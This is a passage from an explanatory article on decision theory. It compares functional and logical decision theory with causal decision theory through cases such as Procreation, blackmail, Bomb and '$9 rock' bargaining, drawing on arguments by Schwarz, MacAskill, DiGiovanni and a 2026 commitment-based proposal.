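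He also describes a case, called Procreation, where he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended having no children, the man might well not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having children. CDT agents in his position stay childless and have much better lives.

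One commenter argues that the case is impossible if each father's choice is certain to match his son's, because no generation can have been the first to choose a miserable life. Schwarz answers that the choices only have to be likely to match. The population standard is hard to apply here because the choices affect who gets born. FDT agents have worse lives on average, but there may be more of them.

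### Reading FDT as a theory of commitment

MacAskill suspects that the two sides are evaluating different things. He reads CDT and EDT as answers to the question of which act is right, and much of what Yudkowsky and Soares write as an answer to the question of which procedure an agent should follow. Similarly, a chess player wins by checkmate, but he may do better by following rules, such as not bringing out his queen too early, than by thinking only about checkmate on every move.

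He suggests using CDT to evaluate both acts and what sort of person to be. Defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma may be the right act, while the right sort of person to be is someone who cooperates, because others can often tell what sort of person they are dealing with. In the demand game, this means someone who meets a $9 rock should take the dollar, although he may have done well to become a person who refuses it.

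A proposal from July 2026 treats FDT as a theory of commitment instead of a theory of rational choice. Both sides agree that it is beneficial to commit in advance to refusing a blackmailer who predicts well. An agent can therefore commit now to always doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. An agent who keeps this commitment acts as FDT recommends, even in Bomb, and needs to believe only that he is keeping an earlier commitment, not that burning to death is rational. Its author thinks that LDT's own account is closer to the truth, but hopes this version will make the recommendations easier to accept.

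People often conflate whether an agent does well to commit to refusing $9 rocks with whether it does well to refuse one when the time comes. A critic can accept that the commitment is a good one and still hold that each refusal is a mistake.

The two readings can give different advice about predictions made before the commitment. Suppose a designer studies a CDT agent on Sunday and leaves a rock, and the agent makes its commitment on Monday. The agent's commitment can't causally affect what the designer did on Sunday, so the agent has no reason to include his rock in it. An LDT agent would include the rock if the designer had worked out what its procedure would output. The proposal's author thinks this hardly matters for people, because nobody has predicted them accurately enough before they commit.

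The commitment also doesn't settle what to demand from an opponent who makes his own commitments. Two people can each promise to do whatever it would have been good to commit to and still disagree about whether that means demanding $5 or $9.

### Which agents designers and competition would favour

If the aim is to find the best procedure for an agent to run, the answer depends on the world the agent will live in. MacAskill notes that in a world where people burn FDT agents at the stake, he would want his child to follow anything but FDT. He thinks the best procedure would look unlike any of the standard theories, because nobody can carry out the calculations those theories require at every moment. He is glad to rely on rough rules himself.

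Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about more than money. If a blackmail victim would rather ruin the blackmailer than submit to her, refusing to pay is the best act even by CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. The same goes for the angry Responder who turns down $1. Such agents still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks the problem practically never arises. They would have to feel this anger only towards people, since otherwise they would also refuse natural rocks.

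In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni questions the claim that competition will favour agents that take one box, though he is very sympathetic to one-boxing and accepted this point only reluctantly. He argues that if a policy of resisting exploitation earns more in the long run, a CDT agent that foresees this can commit to the policy and then do as well as an LDT agent. A supporter of LDT might answer that LDT agents can cooperate without having planned for it. DiGiovanni replies that this works only if their decisions determine each other, which takes more than using the same theory.

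He also points out that nobody can say one way of bargaining is more effective than another without describing the opponents it will meet. For instance, an agent that can't tell $9 rocks apart should refuse some of them only if more than 10% of its opponents are responsive. Two designers with accurate knowledge of different populations could therefore build agents that treat the same rock differently.
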